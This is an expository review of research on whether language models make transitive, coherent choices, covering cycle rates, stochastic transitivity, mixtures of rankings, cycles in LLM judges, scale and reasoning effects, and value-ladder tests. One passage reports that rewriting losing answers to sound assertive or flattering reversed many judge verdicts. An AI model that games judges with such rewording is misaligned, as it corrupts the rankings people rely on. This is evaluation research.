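A single answer to each question barely distinguishes a consistent but noisy (Bradley-Terry) chooser from a cyclic chooser or coin flips. Repeating each question and taking the majority answer makes cycles rarer for the consistent chooser and more common for the cyclic one. Coin flips keep producing cycles however often the questions are repeated, so a cycle among majorities is weak evidence of a real cycle if the win rates are close to 50%. The consistent chooser also cycles equally often in both directions, while the cyclic chooser cycles in the direction of its underlying preferences more than three times as often as in the reverse.

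A low cycle rate can also be misleading. Pokharel and colleagues describe a method that ranks the options at random on each run and answers accordingly. It never cycles, but its rankings are worthless. The researchers also had three small open models compare pairs of households seeking housing and pairs of emergency room patients, using four datasets. A Llama model had the fewest cycles on all four. A Qwen model had the most on three, yet its rankings were the most consistent from one run to the next on all four.

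Pokharel and colleagues also report that the models' cycle rates stayed flat as the number of cases grew, whereas a Bradley-Terry chooser with evenly spaced options would cycle less and less. This is weak evidence against a single noisy ranking, because they built the smaller sets by drawing cases at random from the full set, and a random subset has the same cycle rate on average as the full set for any chooser.

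### Transitivity as a condition on win rates

Because answers vary from run to run, theorists restate transitivity as a condition on win rates. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that, under the same conditions, A's win rate against C is at least as high as the larger of the other two win rates. Moderate stochastic transitivity, which *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) presents alongside the other two, requires only that it is at least as high as the smaller.

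Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. A must then beat C at least 50% of the time to satisfy the weak condition, and at least 80% to satisfy the strong one.

The weak condition holds when the majority choices fit one ranking, so a cycle among clear majorities always violates it. The strong condition follows if every option has a score on a single scale, with the same noise for each. If A scores above B and B scores above C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so the model should choose A over C at least as consistently as it chooses A over B or B over C.

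Choices based on a single ranking can still break the strong condition if some options' scores are noisier than others. In the Thurstone model, suppose A, B and C have average scores of 1, 0 and −0.5, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 2. A beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, but A beats C only 77% of the time because C's score varies enough to sometimes exceed A's. The majority choices still fit the ranking A, B, C.

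A chooser may also have several consistent rankings and draw one of them at random for each question. In this mixture of orderings, the win rate of A over B is the total probability of the rankings that place A above B. Suppose the chooser uses each of the three rankings in Condorcet's paradox (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B) a third of the time. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, although every answer comes from a consistent ranking.

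Mixtures cannot produce every cycle. No ranking can place A above B, B above C and C above A all at once, so each ranking agrees with at most two of the three. The three win rates around a circle can therefore add up to at most 2. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, write the same limit as

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

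Three win rates of 75% around the cycle add up to 2.25, which no mixture can produce. The table applies the three conditions to some example win rates.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 85% | holds | holds | holds |
| 70% | 80% | 60% | holds | fails | holds |
| 90% | 90% | 60% | holds | fails | fails |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | fails | fails | holds |
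| 75% | 75% | 25% | fails | fails | fails |

A chooser that flips a coin satisfies all three conditions, because its win rates are all 50%. A chooser that draws a ranking at random from all possible rankings has the same win rates.

### Few violations in older Llama models

Song and colleagues tested the weak and mixture conditions on ten of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Five were base models, which continue a text, and five were chat or instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to answer users.

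The options were gambles from experiments on people. Three of the five sets came from a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky, who designed them to draw out cycles. One set runs from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00, with each step lowering the prize by 25 cents and raising the probability by one twenty-fourth. A person who chooses the larger prize between neighboring gambles but the higher probability between the two end gambles will cycle, much like the professor with three contracts.

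Song and colleagues wrote the gambles in six formats, with probabilities as fractions or percentages and prizes with or without a dollar sign. Each model answered every pair 20 times in each format, 10 times in each order, for 60,000 answers in all. They then computed Bayes factors to compare how well the answers were predicted by a transitive model and by a model that allows any win rates. They counted a value below 0.316 as a violation of transitivity and a value above 3.16 as support for it.

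Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors showed a violation, ten of the mixture condition and one of the weak condition. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, and seven came from a single model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six occurred when the prompt gave probabilities as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize.

This is good evidence against strong cycles in these models, but weaker evidence that they had stable preferences, since a model that chooses at random easily passes the mixture test. A model can fail that test only if at least one of its win rates is more lopsided than two to one. Song and colleagues suggest that the chat versions failed because their extra training made their answers more variable. Given the two-to-one threshold, they may instead have failed because they chose more decisively.

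The Bayes factors also favored the mixture over the weak condition in most cases, but this does not show that the models drew on several rankings. With five options, 5% of possible combinations of win rates satisfy the mixture condition, compared with 12% for the weak condition. When the answers fit both conditions, the stricter one gets the higher Bayes factor.

A stricter test would exclude language models that choose at random. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), a study of seven moral principles, includes a statistical model with one fixed ranking, which choices must follow at least 90% of the time on every pair.

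Song and colleagues also tested old models, Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024). They limited each answer to one token, which left no room for reasoning.

### Seven newer models and four tasks

Chawla, Thompson and Young tested newer open-weight models and found far more inconsistency. They gave each model all 1,225 pairs of the 50 items in each task, showing each pair in both orders and labeling the options with random letters so that a bias toward "A" could not favor one item. They wrote four versions of every prompt, two of which gave the model a role, such as professional comedian.

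Their test asks whether any single ranking with the same noise for every item could explain the answers. It has four steps:

1. Compute each item's average win rate against the other 49.
2. Fit a curve that turns the gap between two items' averages into a win rate. The curve can have any shape, provided that a larger gap never gives a lower win rate.
3. Use the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers, with as many trials per pair as in the experiment.
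4. Measure how far the win rates fall short of strong stochastic transitivity, and compare the real shortfall with the simulated ones.

If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time, the shortfall is 20 percentage points. The simulation is needed because a single noisy ranking also produces some shortfalls by chance.

Nearly every combination of model and task failed this test, even when the researchers ran it separately for each of the eight combinations of prompt and order. The average excess over the simulated shortfall ranged from 0.02 percentage points per triple, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway-car dilemmas. With 19,600 triples per task, the test can detect differences far too small to matter in practice.

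Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking, however noisy, explains the answers. The test supports a narrower conclusion, because it assumes the same amount of noise for every item. A model may be decisive about isotopes it knows and guess about the rest. It would then have one ranking with uneven noise, as in the Thurstone example, and could fail the test without any cycle in its majority preferences.

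The researchers next fitted a mixture of up to five rankings. For each answer, the fitted model draws one ranking according to its weight, then either flips a coin or chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule. The table gives the effective number of rankings, which is 1 if one ranking has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. An asterisk marks fits the researchers flag as unreliable because the estimation did not converge.

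| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

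One ranking was enough in eight of the 28 fits, including three of the four for Gemma 4. Counts near five are hard to interpret because the researchers allowed no more than five rankings. On artificial data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

Mixtures also predicted unseen answers better than a single ranking did in many cases. The researchers hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, predicted them by fitting the rest, and repeated this for each fifth. The improvement was clearest on half-lives and moral dilemmas. On jokes and city populations, mixtures did little or no better, although the table shows several rankings for most models on both tasks. The extra rankings there may therefore describe quirks of the sample.

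### Whether several rankings mean several sets of values

Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model is like a parliament whose members each have consistent values. Their evidence is strongest for the moral dilemmas. They also fitted a mixture of rankings to people's answers to the same dilemmas and found three. The largest, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives. Gemma 4's single ranking resembled the largest human one (correlation 0.68).

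A natural explanation for the cycles in the human rankings is that the answers came from many people, who may disagree with one another. In a single model, several other processes could produce cycles.

A model may need more than one ranking simply because it is confused. Four of the seven models needed at least two rankings to fit their answers about city populations, a factual question that doesn't depend on values. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver, the 19th-largest city in the United States, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as persistent confusion about particular cities. The fitting method can't distinguish a confused model from one with plural values, so the interpretation depends on the subject of the question.

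A model may also compare different pairs on different grounds. It might judge an athlete against an executive by occupation, and an old woman against an athlete by age. Such a rule can produce a cycle without any randomness, while a mixture of rankings cannot produce win rates that add up to more than 2 around a cycle of three options. Chawla and colleagues mention this explanation and correlated noise across items, but they fitted only the mixture. They acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish correlated noise from a mixture of rankings.

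Differences between prompts may also account for some of the rankings. The researchers controlled for prompt and order when they tested for inconsistency, but the mixture model accounts for neither. If a language model judges jokes one way as a professional comedian and another way without that role, the pooled answers will look like two rankings.

Even exact win rates can fit more than one mixture. A chooser that uses the ranking A, B, C half the time and its reverse the other half produces a 50% win rate on every pair, and so does one that flips a coin. The Bradley-Terry rule narrows the possibilities only if it describes the choices correctly.

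Eight fits needed only one ranking, which is a further problem for the idea that inconsistency comes from using several rankings. OLMo 3 needed only one for half-lives, yet its excess shortfall on that task was 7.7 percentage points, among the largest in the study. Something else, such as uneven noise, must therefore cause the inconsistency in at least some models.

Chawla and colleagues say they have not checked the fitted rankings independently, and suggest looking for them in the models' written reasoning or internal activity. Another check would be to ask about A, B and C together in one prompt. A model that draws one ranking per response should give three consistent answers every time, though the ranking would change between responses. A model that draws a new ranking for every comparison would still cycle, and might refuse the next trade in a money pump. So far, the evidence supports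 the claim that several rankings summarize some models' choices better than one does, but it does not establish that the models hold several sets of values.

### Cycles in models that judge text

Many of the published cycle rates come from language models that act as judges. A judge reads two pieces of text and picks the better one, and developers use the results to compare AI systems or to train new ones.

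Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare three systems' answers to the same instructions, showing them each pair in both orders. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models judge the coherence of eight summaries for each of 30 documents. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, studied judges of long answers to open questions. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, studied judges of chatbot responses.

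| Study | Judge | Reported cycle rate |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% |
| Gupta and Kumar | GPT-4o mini | 1.4% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% |
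| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 7.6% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 10.8% |

Within a model family, larger models tend to have lower cycle rates. Rates from different studies are not directly comparable, because the studies use different texts and may count cycles differently. Choosing at random produces a cycle in 25% of all triples, but in 50% of the triples where the first two choices were A over B and B over C. Jahan and colleagues exclude triples whose first two answers do not form such a chain, so the 50% baseline may apply to their figures.

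Close comparisons explain many of the cycles. GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rate was lowest, at 4.0%, when the three systems it compared differed clearly in ability, and highest, at 8.5%, when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate stayed near what random choices would produce in every case, and Xu and colleagues suggest that it could not tell good answers from bad ones. When they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, the win rates among 20 systems contained no cycles.

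Gupta and Kumar emphasize that cycles were widespread. Between 33% and 50% of documents had at least one cycle in coherence judgments, and the share reached 67% for one judge of fluency. But each document's eight summaries form 56 triples, so even a low rate of cycles will affect many documents. Llama 3.1 produced cycles in 0.8% of triples. If these fell at random, about 36% of documents would have at least one, and the observed share was 33%. The worst document is more informative. Mistral Small produced cycles in 17 of its 56 triples, when coin flips would produce 14 on average and the maximum is 20, so its verdicts on that document were no more consistent than guesses.

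Judges can also produce more cycles when they reason before giving a verdict. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek's V2 chat model gave cycle-free verdicts on 93% of random sets of five summaries when it answered directly, but on only 79% when it reasoned first. Coin flips would give cycle-free verdicts on 12% of sets. Liu and colleagues suspect that the written reasoning shifts the standard from one comparison to the next, so that the verdicts would come from a mixture of orderings. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also reports more cycles with reasoning, even though the reasoning made the verdicts more accurate. Judges that gave each text its own score produced almost no cycles, since scores can always be ranked.

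A cycle in a judge's verdicts is a different kind of failure from a preference cycle. The judge compares texts against a standard given in the prompt, such as coherence. If the texts differ in coherence, a cycle contains at least one mistake, and researchers can look for it by comparing the verdicts with human ratings. They have no such check on whether a model should prefer one holiday to another. In all four of Chawla and colleagues' tasks, the model also makes judgments, such as which joke is funnier, rather than stating its own preferences.

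A judge also doesn't get to keep either text it compares, so its verdicts are weak evidence of whether it would pay to exchange one for the other. Its cycles harm the people who use its rankings. Xu and colleagues found that the order of AI systems on a leaderboard depended on which system served as the common opponent. There are simpler ways to mislead a judge than exploiting a cycle. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote losing answers to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, which reversed about 35% of verdicts when judges compared answers directly and about 9% when they scored each answer separately.

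## Whether larger models have fewer cycles

Among language models that judge text, the larger member of a family usually produces fewer cycles. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., February 2025, later at NeurIPS) claims more broadly that a model's preferences become more coherent as the model grows. A June 2026 study used a harder test and found no such effect of size, although reasoning helped some models.

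### The trend with scale

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They asked about 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, 20 times each, and fitted a Thurstone model to the answers. An appendix to the conference version lists 33 models for most experiments, so the count of 23 may be out of date.

The researchers measured coherence in three ways. A model's average confidence is the share of the 20 answers that goes to the favored option, averaged over all pairs. Its cycle rate is the share of randomly drawn triples in which its choices form a cycle. The third measure is how well the fitted utilities predict the model's choices. They compared each measure with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects.

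| Measure | Correlation with MMLU, February 2025 | Correlation with MMLU, conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Logarithm of the cycle rate | −0.79 | −0.79 |
| Fit of the utilities | −0.77 (prediction loss) | 0.76 (prediction accuracy) |

The last correlation changes sign only because the conference version measures fit by accuracy on held-out pairs, where higher is better, instead of by a loss, where lower is better. A correlation of −0.79 means test scores account for about 62% of the variation in the logarithm of the cycle rate.

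Both versions of *Utility Engineering* state that the cycle rate falls below 1% for the largest models. The conference version also gives figures for GPT-4o and for a simulated model that answers by flipping a coin.

| Measure | Coin flips | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 58.7% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 50.3% | 92.0% |
| Logarithm of the cycle rate | −0.484 | −1.61 |

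Coin flips score 58.7% on confidence rather than 50% because 20 flips rarely split evenly. If the logarithms are to base 10, as in the paper's graph, GPT-4o cycled in 2.5% of triples, not below 1%. The same conversion gives 33% for coin flips, although a plain count of cycles would give 25%. The researchers therefore probably counted cycles differently, perhaps because of how they treated 10–10 ties, so their rates are hard to compare with those of other studies. GPT-4o cycled much less often than coin flips however the figures are read.

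### What the trend leaves open

A model that becomes more decisive will cycle less even if its ranking stays the same. In the conference version, higher test scores correlate more strongly with higher confidence than with a lower cycle rate, so growing decisiveness could explain much or all of the drop in the cycle rate.

Held-out accuracy, which measures how well the utilities fit, has the same weakness. It compares the predicted favorite with the option that won most of the 20 answers. When a model is nearly indifferent, the winner is a matter of chance, and no utility function can predict it. To separate decisiveness from consistency, researchers would have to compare each model with a single noisy ranking that is equally decisive. Chawla and colleagues made this kind of comparison on seven newer models, and nearly all of the results were too inconsistent to come from such a ranking.

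Order effects add to the problem. Mazeika and colleagues found that even GPT-4o sometimes answers "A" whichever option carries that letter. Offered 3,000 dollars or a car, it chose A in both orders, but in both orders it chose the money when the amount was 10,000 dollars and the car when it was 1,000. They concluded that always answering "A" is a learned way to express indifference, and showed that the utilities fit much better after pooling the two orders.

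A simpler explanation that fits the same facts is that the letter A carries a fixed bonus, which would decide close choices but be outweighed by large differences in value. On either explanation, pooling turns a position-driven answer into a 50–50 split. The researchers found that such answers become rarer as models grow, so part of the fall in cycles may come from a weaker position bias.

The horizontal axis of these graphs also shows test scores rather than model size. On MMLU, the test Mazeika and colleagues use, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion both score higher than Llama 2 with 13 billion, which is about a year older. Models with higher scores tend to be larger, but they also tend to be newer and better trained, and a correlation across 23 models cannot separate these causes.

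A utility function that fits a model's answers does not necessarily guide what the model does, but Mazeika and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that it does. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and checked whether the model named the outcome with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. The researchers also trained probes, which are linear formulas that predict an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity. The probes performed near chance on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, but on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion they were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities.

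A model that names a painting is still only answering a question, and no painting is at stake. A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with utility, such as how pleasant an outcome sounds. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* found contrary evidence, since the outcomes that models ranked highly did not motivate them.

### A harder test with value ladders

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested coherence with outcomes whose order is clear in advance. A model that prefers A to X should also prefer an improved version of A to X. If it prefers X to the improved version, its preferences form a cycle, with the improved A over A, A over X, and X over the improved A.

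The researchers started from the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, leaving out those that have no natural scale of quality, such as the abolition of the Electoral College, and those that differ only in an amount of money. They turned each remaining outcome into a "value ladder" of seven versions, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. For example, the ladder for a person being happy for ten minutes runs from a faint flicker of contentment to a happiness more intense than any they have known. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions, and human reviewers picked out 35 ladders for revision.

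This produced 146 ladders, which the researchers screened with three tests, using GPT-5.5 as the judge. In one, the judge compared every pair of steps in both orders and had to agree with the intended ranking at least 95% of the time. In another, it had to put all seven steps in the right order. In the third, it checked whether each step changed only the intended property and was a clear improvement. One hundred ladders passed all three tests.

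The test of single steps was lenient. The researchers dropped a ladder only on strong evidence against it, so they kept 115 of the 146 ladders despite inconclusive results. Only 9 clearly passed. Some steps may therefore change more than one thing. If a "better" version of a policy also adds something a model dislikes, it would be reasonable for that version to win less often.

Each model then compared all seven steps of each ladder with 30 fixed alternatives from other topics, 10 times in each order and at a temperature of zero. A ladder's seven win rates against one alternative form a curve, so each model produced 3,000 curves. The researchers' main measure is the share of curves that never fall from one step to the next, which they call strict monotonicity.

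The table also shows how often each model ordered the steps correctly when it compared them directly, and how often a statistical test found a rising trend in a curve.

| Model | Reasoning | Steps ordered correctly | Curves that never fall | Curves with a rising trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | off | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | on | 98.5% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | off | 98.4% | 54.1% | 82.3% |
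| GPT-5.4 Mini | on | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | off | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | on | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | off | 98.8% | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | on | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | off | 98.6% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | on | 97.5% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | off | 97.7% | 71.9% | 89.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | on | 94.2% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
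| Mistral Small | on | 98.9% | 59.8% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | off | 95.9% | 60.0% | 81.5% |
| Ministral 3B | off | 90.8% | 58.2% | 83.6% |
| GLM-4.5 Base | off | not measured | 10.1% | 87.4% |

On average, models ordered the steps correctly 97.3% of the time, but only 59.5% of their win-rate curves never fell. For example, when GLM-4.5 Hybrid compared each step of the happiness ladder with saving one alligator from death, the win rate for happiness fell between the third and fourth steps and again between the sixth and seventh. The model therefore chose the greatest happiness less often than the next greatest.

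The models responded to the ladders. The researchers fitted a formula to 80% of each ladder's comparisons and used it to predict the rest. For 95.1% of ladder-model combinations, knowing the step improved the predictions by more than chance would. Most curves rise overall, with dips along the way.

### What a dip shows

The main measure can be too easy or too hard to pass. A model that always takes the first option would win 10 of its 20 trials at every step, so all 3,000 of its curves would be flat and it would score 100%. A flat curve can also be sensible. A model that would rather save a life than have any amount of happiness would choose the life in every trial, at every step of the ladder.

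But one stray answer can make a curve fail. If a ladder has 20 trials at each step and wins only one trial, at the third step, its wins are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the curve fails because the wins fall from 1 to 0.

Noise alone can cause many failures. *Incoherent Values?* gives the win rates 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% as an example of a curve that passes. If those are a model's true rates and it makes 20 independent choices at each step, its measured curve will have no dips only about 40% of the time. Choices at a temperature of zero vary much less, so the calculation overstates the noise in this experiment. The researchers describe a resampling check for noise, but their main score does not use it.

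Flat curves help explain why Claude Opus 4.6 came first. The researchers note that its average curve is notably flat, and with reasoning on, only 58.0% of its curves had a rising trend, the lowest share in the table. So at most 58.0% of its curves both rise and never fall. For Nemotron 3 Super with reasoning off, that share is at least 61.5%, because 71.9% of its curves never fall and 89.6% have a rising trend. Nemotron therefore does better than Opus by this stricter standard.

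A real dip is still a serious inconsistency, but it is not always a cycle. The table gives two hypothetical cases in which a model always prefers step 5 to step 4 and compares both with an alternative X.

| Case | Step 4 over X | Step 5 over X | Majority cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dip above one half | 90% | 70% | no |
| Dip across one half | 60% | 40% | yes |

In the upper row, step 5 beats step 4 every time and step 4 beats X 90% of the time. Under strong stochastic transitivity, step 5 should then beat X every time, but it does so only 70% of the time. The majority choices still fit the ranking step 5, step 4, X. In the lower row, most answers favor step 5 over step 4, step 4 over X, and X over step 5, which is a preference cycle.

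The study's companion website describes any failure of the win rate to rise as a cycle, but only dips that cross one half are cycles. Since 40.5% of curves have a dip, at most 40.5% contain a majority cycle, and the true share could be much lower.

A real dip is in one respect stronger evidence than an ordinary cycle, because a mixture of several consistent rankings can produce a cycle among three unrelated options but cannot produce either case in the table. Every ranking in the mixture would have to place step 5 above step 4, so whenever step 4 beat X, step 5 would beat X too. More generally, a mixture can lower the win rate by at most the share of trials in which the model prefers the worse step. If a model orders two neighboring steps correctly 98% of the time, that limit is 2 percentage points. Larger real dips must have another cause, such as the model weighing different considerations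 in different comparisons.

The researchers also argue that the failures cannot be simple noise because they cluster in certain topics. With reasoning off, an average of 68% of curves about life and species never fell, compared with 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. The researchers suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data.

The numbers are too small to support much of this. Only one of the 100 ladders concerns religion, three concern personal freedom, and four concern life and species. Noise would also cause more dips where the options are close in value.

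### Size and reasoning on the ladders

Within the GPT-5.4 family, Mini, the middle size, did best. With reasoning off, 54.1% of its curves never fell, compared with 25.3% of Nano's and 41.3% of the standard model's. Mini was also best with reasoning on. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (60.0%) and Ministral with 3 billion (58.2%) did about as well as GPT-5.4 with reasoning on (58.6%).

The researchers conclude that larger models are not necessarily more coherent. They suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model more coherent, but they did not test this.

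In the direct comparisons between steps, by contrast, accuracy rose from Nano to Mini to the standard model. With reasoning off, Nano ordered 95.8% of the pairs correctly, Mini 98.4% and the standard model 99.0%. Nano made no mistakes on 24 of the 100 ladders, Mini on 56 and the standard model on 70. With reasoning on, the number of ladders without mistakes rose to 64, 79 and 85. Ministral, the smallest model in the study, was the least accurate.

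Larger models are therefore better at telling which of two similar outcomes is better, which matches Mazeika and colleagues' result. They are not clearly better at keeping that order when they compare each outcome with something unrelated. OpenAI's models may have an advantage in the direct comparisons, because the researchers kept only ladders whose order matched GPT-5.5's.

Reasoning raised the share of curves that never fall for all three sizes of GPT-5.4, by 32.9 percentage points for Nano, 20.2 for Mini and 17.3 for the standard model. Nano with reasoning did better than the standard model without it, and the researchers infer that reasoning matters more than size.

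The other families give much weaker support. Reasoning added 4.1 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.1 for Nemotron 3 Super, but it lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score from 79.5% to 70.7%. These three models started between 71.9% and 79.5%, so they had less room to improve than the GPT-5.4 models, but that does not explain why GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score fell.

Some of the gain in the GPT-5.4 family may come from flatter curves. In all three sizes, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a rising trend by 9 to 12 percentage points. A model that becomes more certain will have more curves that stay flat at 0% or 100%, and those curves pass. The reasoning runs also used a different prompt, which invited the model to think before giving a final answer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasoning setting.

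### Models that must do what they choose

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested again whether larger models have fewer cycles, using 20 newer models, up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose between two tasks and then had to do the one it chose. This partly answers the objection that a stated preference has no consequences.

One experiment used 200 questions in ten categories, most of them real questions from the website Quora. Another used professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy, taken from the GDPval benchmark. To save money, the researchers stopped work on the professional tasks after 300 tokens, but they did not tell the models this in advance.

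Many of the newer models score near the top of MMLU, so the researchers used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score on which their models ranged from 12 to 57. On the Quora questions, models with higher scores tended to have fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67) and stronger preferences (0.51), so decisiveness and consistency again rose together.

Position bias accounts for part of the result. Wang and colleagues randomized which task came first and counted cycles in the raw choices, so a model that always picks the first task is effectively choosing between the tasks at random, which produces cycles in about 25% of triples. When they left out the models with a strong position bias, the correlation on the Quora questions weakened to −0.60 across 14 models. On the professional tasks it was only −0.25 across 13 models, which could easily be due to chance.

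The filtered figures are better evidence of whether more capable models rank the tasks more consistently. They suggest a moderate trend for questions and no reliable trend for professional tasks. The researchers prefer the figures for all the models, because a model whose choices form cycles is incoherent whatever the cause, which is a fair point about how the model behaves.

The index does not measure size either. Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters scores 37, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion scores 14. In this sample, none of the six lowest-scoring models reasoned before answering, while the six highest-scoring models either always reasoned or could choose to. The correlation could therefore reflect reasoning as much as any other kind of progress.

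The seven 2026 models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* show little sign of a trend with size. Their fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with average accuracies ranging only from 93.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 95.6% for Qwen 3.6 Plus. Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters reached 93.6%, and all the models passed the study's checks for transitivity. When most models score this high, a test built on clear choices among familiar outcomes can't distinguish between them.

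### Size, post-training and reasoning compared

Comparisons within a model family are the best evidence on the effect of size, because the models share much of their training. On Buchanan and Foster's portfolio menus, the larger model was at least as transitive as the smaller in the Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o families. These results and the direct comparisons in the ladder study suggest that, within a family, larger models make fewer simple ordering mistakes. The gap is often small, and the ladder curves show that it does not extend to every kind of consistency.

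There is less evidence on post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Only 10.1% of the curves from GLM-4.5 Base never fell, compared with 79.5% for the Hybrid version with reasoning off. The researchers think this supports the idea that a base model is a blend of many possible characters and that post-training selects among them.

The two scores may not be comparable, because the researchers measured the base model's choices from its token probabilities and the others' from 20 sampled answers. If they used those probabilities directly as win rates, a fall from 40.2% to 40.1% would make a curve fail, but a fall that small would usually not show up in the sampled answers. The base model's curves trended upward 87.4% of the time, more often than the Hybrid's, so it clearly responded to the ladders.

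In Song and colleagues' work on older Llama models, every violation of transitivity came from a chat or instruct version, which seems to point in the opposite direction. The two results are compatible if post-training mainly makes models more decisive. A base model with win rates close to 50% easily passes a test that allows for random choice, but small fluctuations will make it fail a test that permits no dips. Neither study shows that post-training gives a model a more consistent ranking.

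Reasoning has the largest measured effect on the ladders, but only one family shows large gains. In other settings, models trained to reason were less affected by the order and wording of gambles, while some models judging text produced more cycles when they reasoned first. A model can calculate a gamble's average payoff, but it has no such calculation for comparing human happiness with an alligator's life, so it may weigh different considerations each time it reasons and reach different answers.

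## Choices with budgets, lotteries and stated prices

A cycle rate gives every cycle the same weight, whether the options in it are nearly equal or very different in value. Economists have other tests that express the size of an inconsistency in money. In these tests, the chooser divides a budget between goods as their prices change, picks between lotteries, or states what something is worth.

### Revealed preference and two indices

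When a shopper buys one basket of goods but could have afforded another, economists conclude that she likes the one she bought at least as much as the other. If the other basket cost less, they conclude that she likes hers more, because she could have bought the cheaper one and spent the change on something extra. They call this method revealed preference.

If a shopper buys x when she could afford y, and later buys y when she could afford z, her purchases together reveal that she finds x at least as good as z. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that if her purchases reveal, directly or through such a chain, that one option is at least as good as another, she never buy the second at prices that make the first strictly cheaper.

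A violation can involve as few as two baskets. In the table, (4, 2) means four units of the first good and two of the second, and prices are listed in the same order.

| Prices | Cost of (4, 2) | Cost of (2, 4) | What the agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 10 | 8 | (4, 2) |
| (1, 2) | 8 | 10 | (2, 4) |

Each time, the agent pays 10 for one basket when the other costs 8, so its purchases reveal that it prefers (4, 2) to (2, 4) and also (2, 4) to (4, 2).

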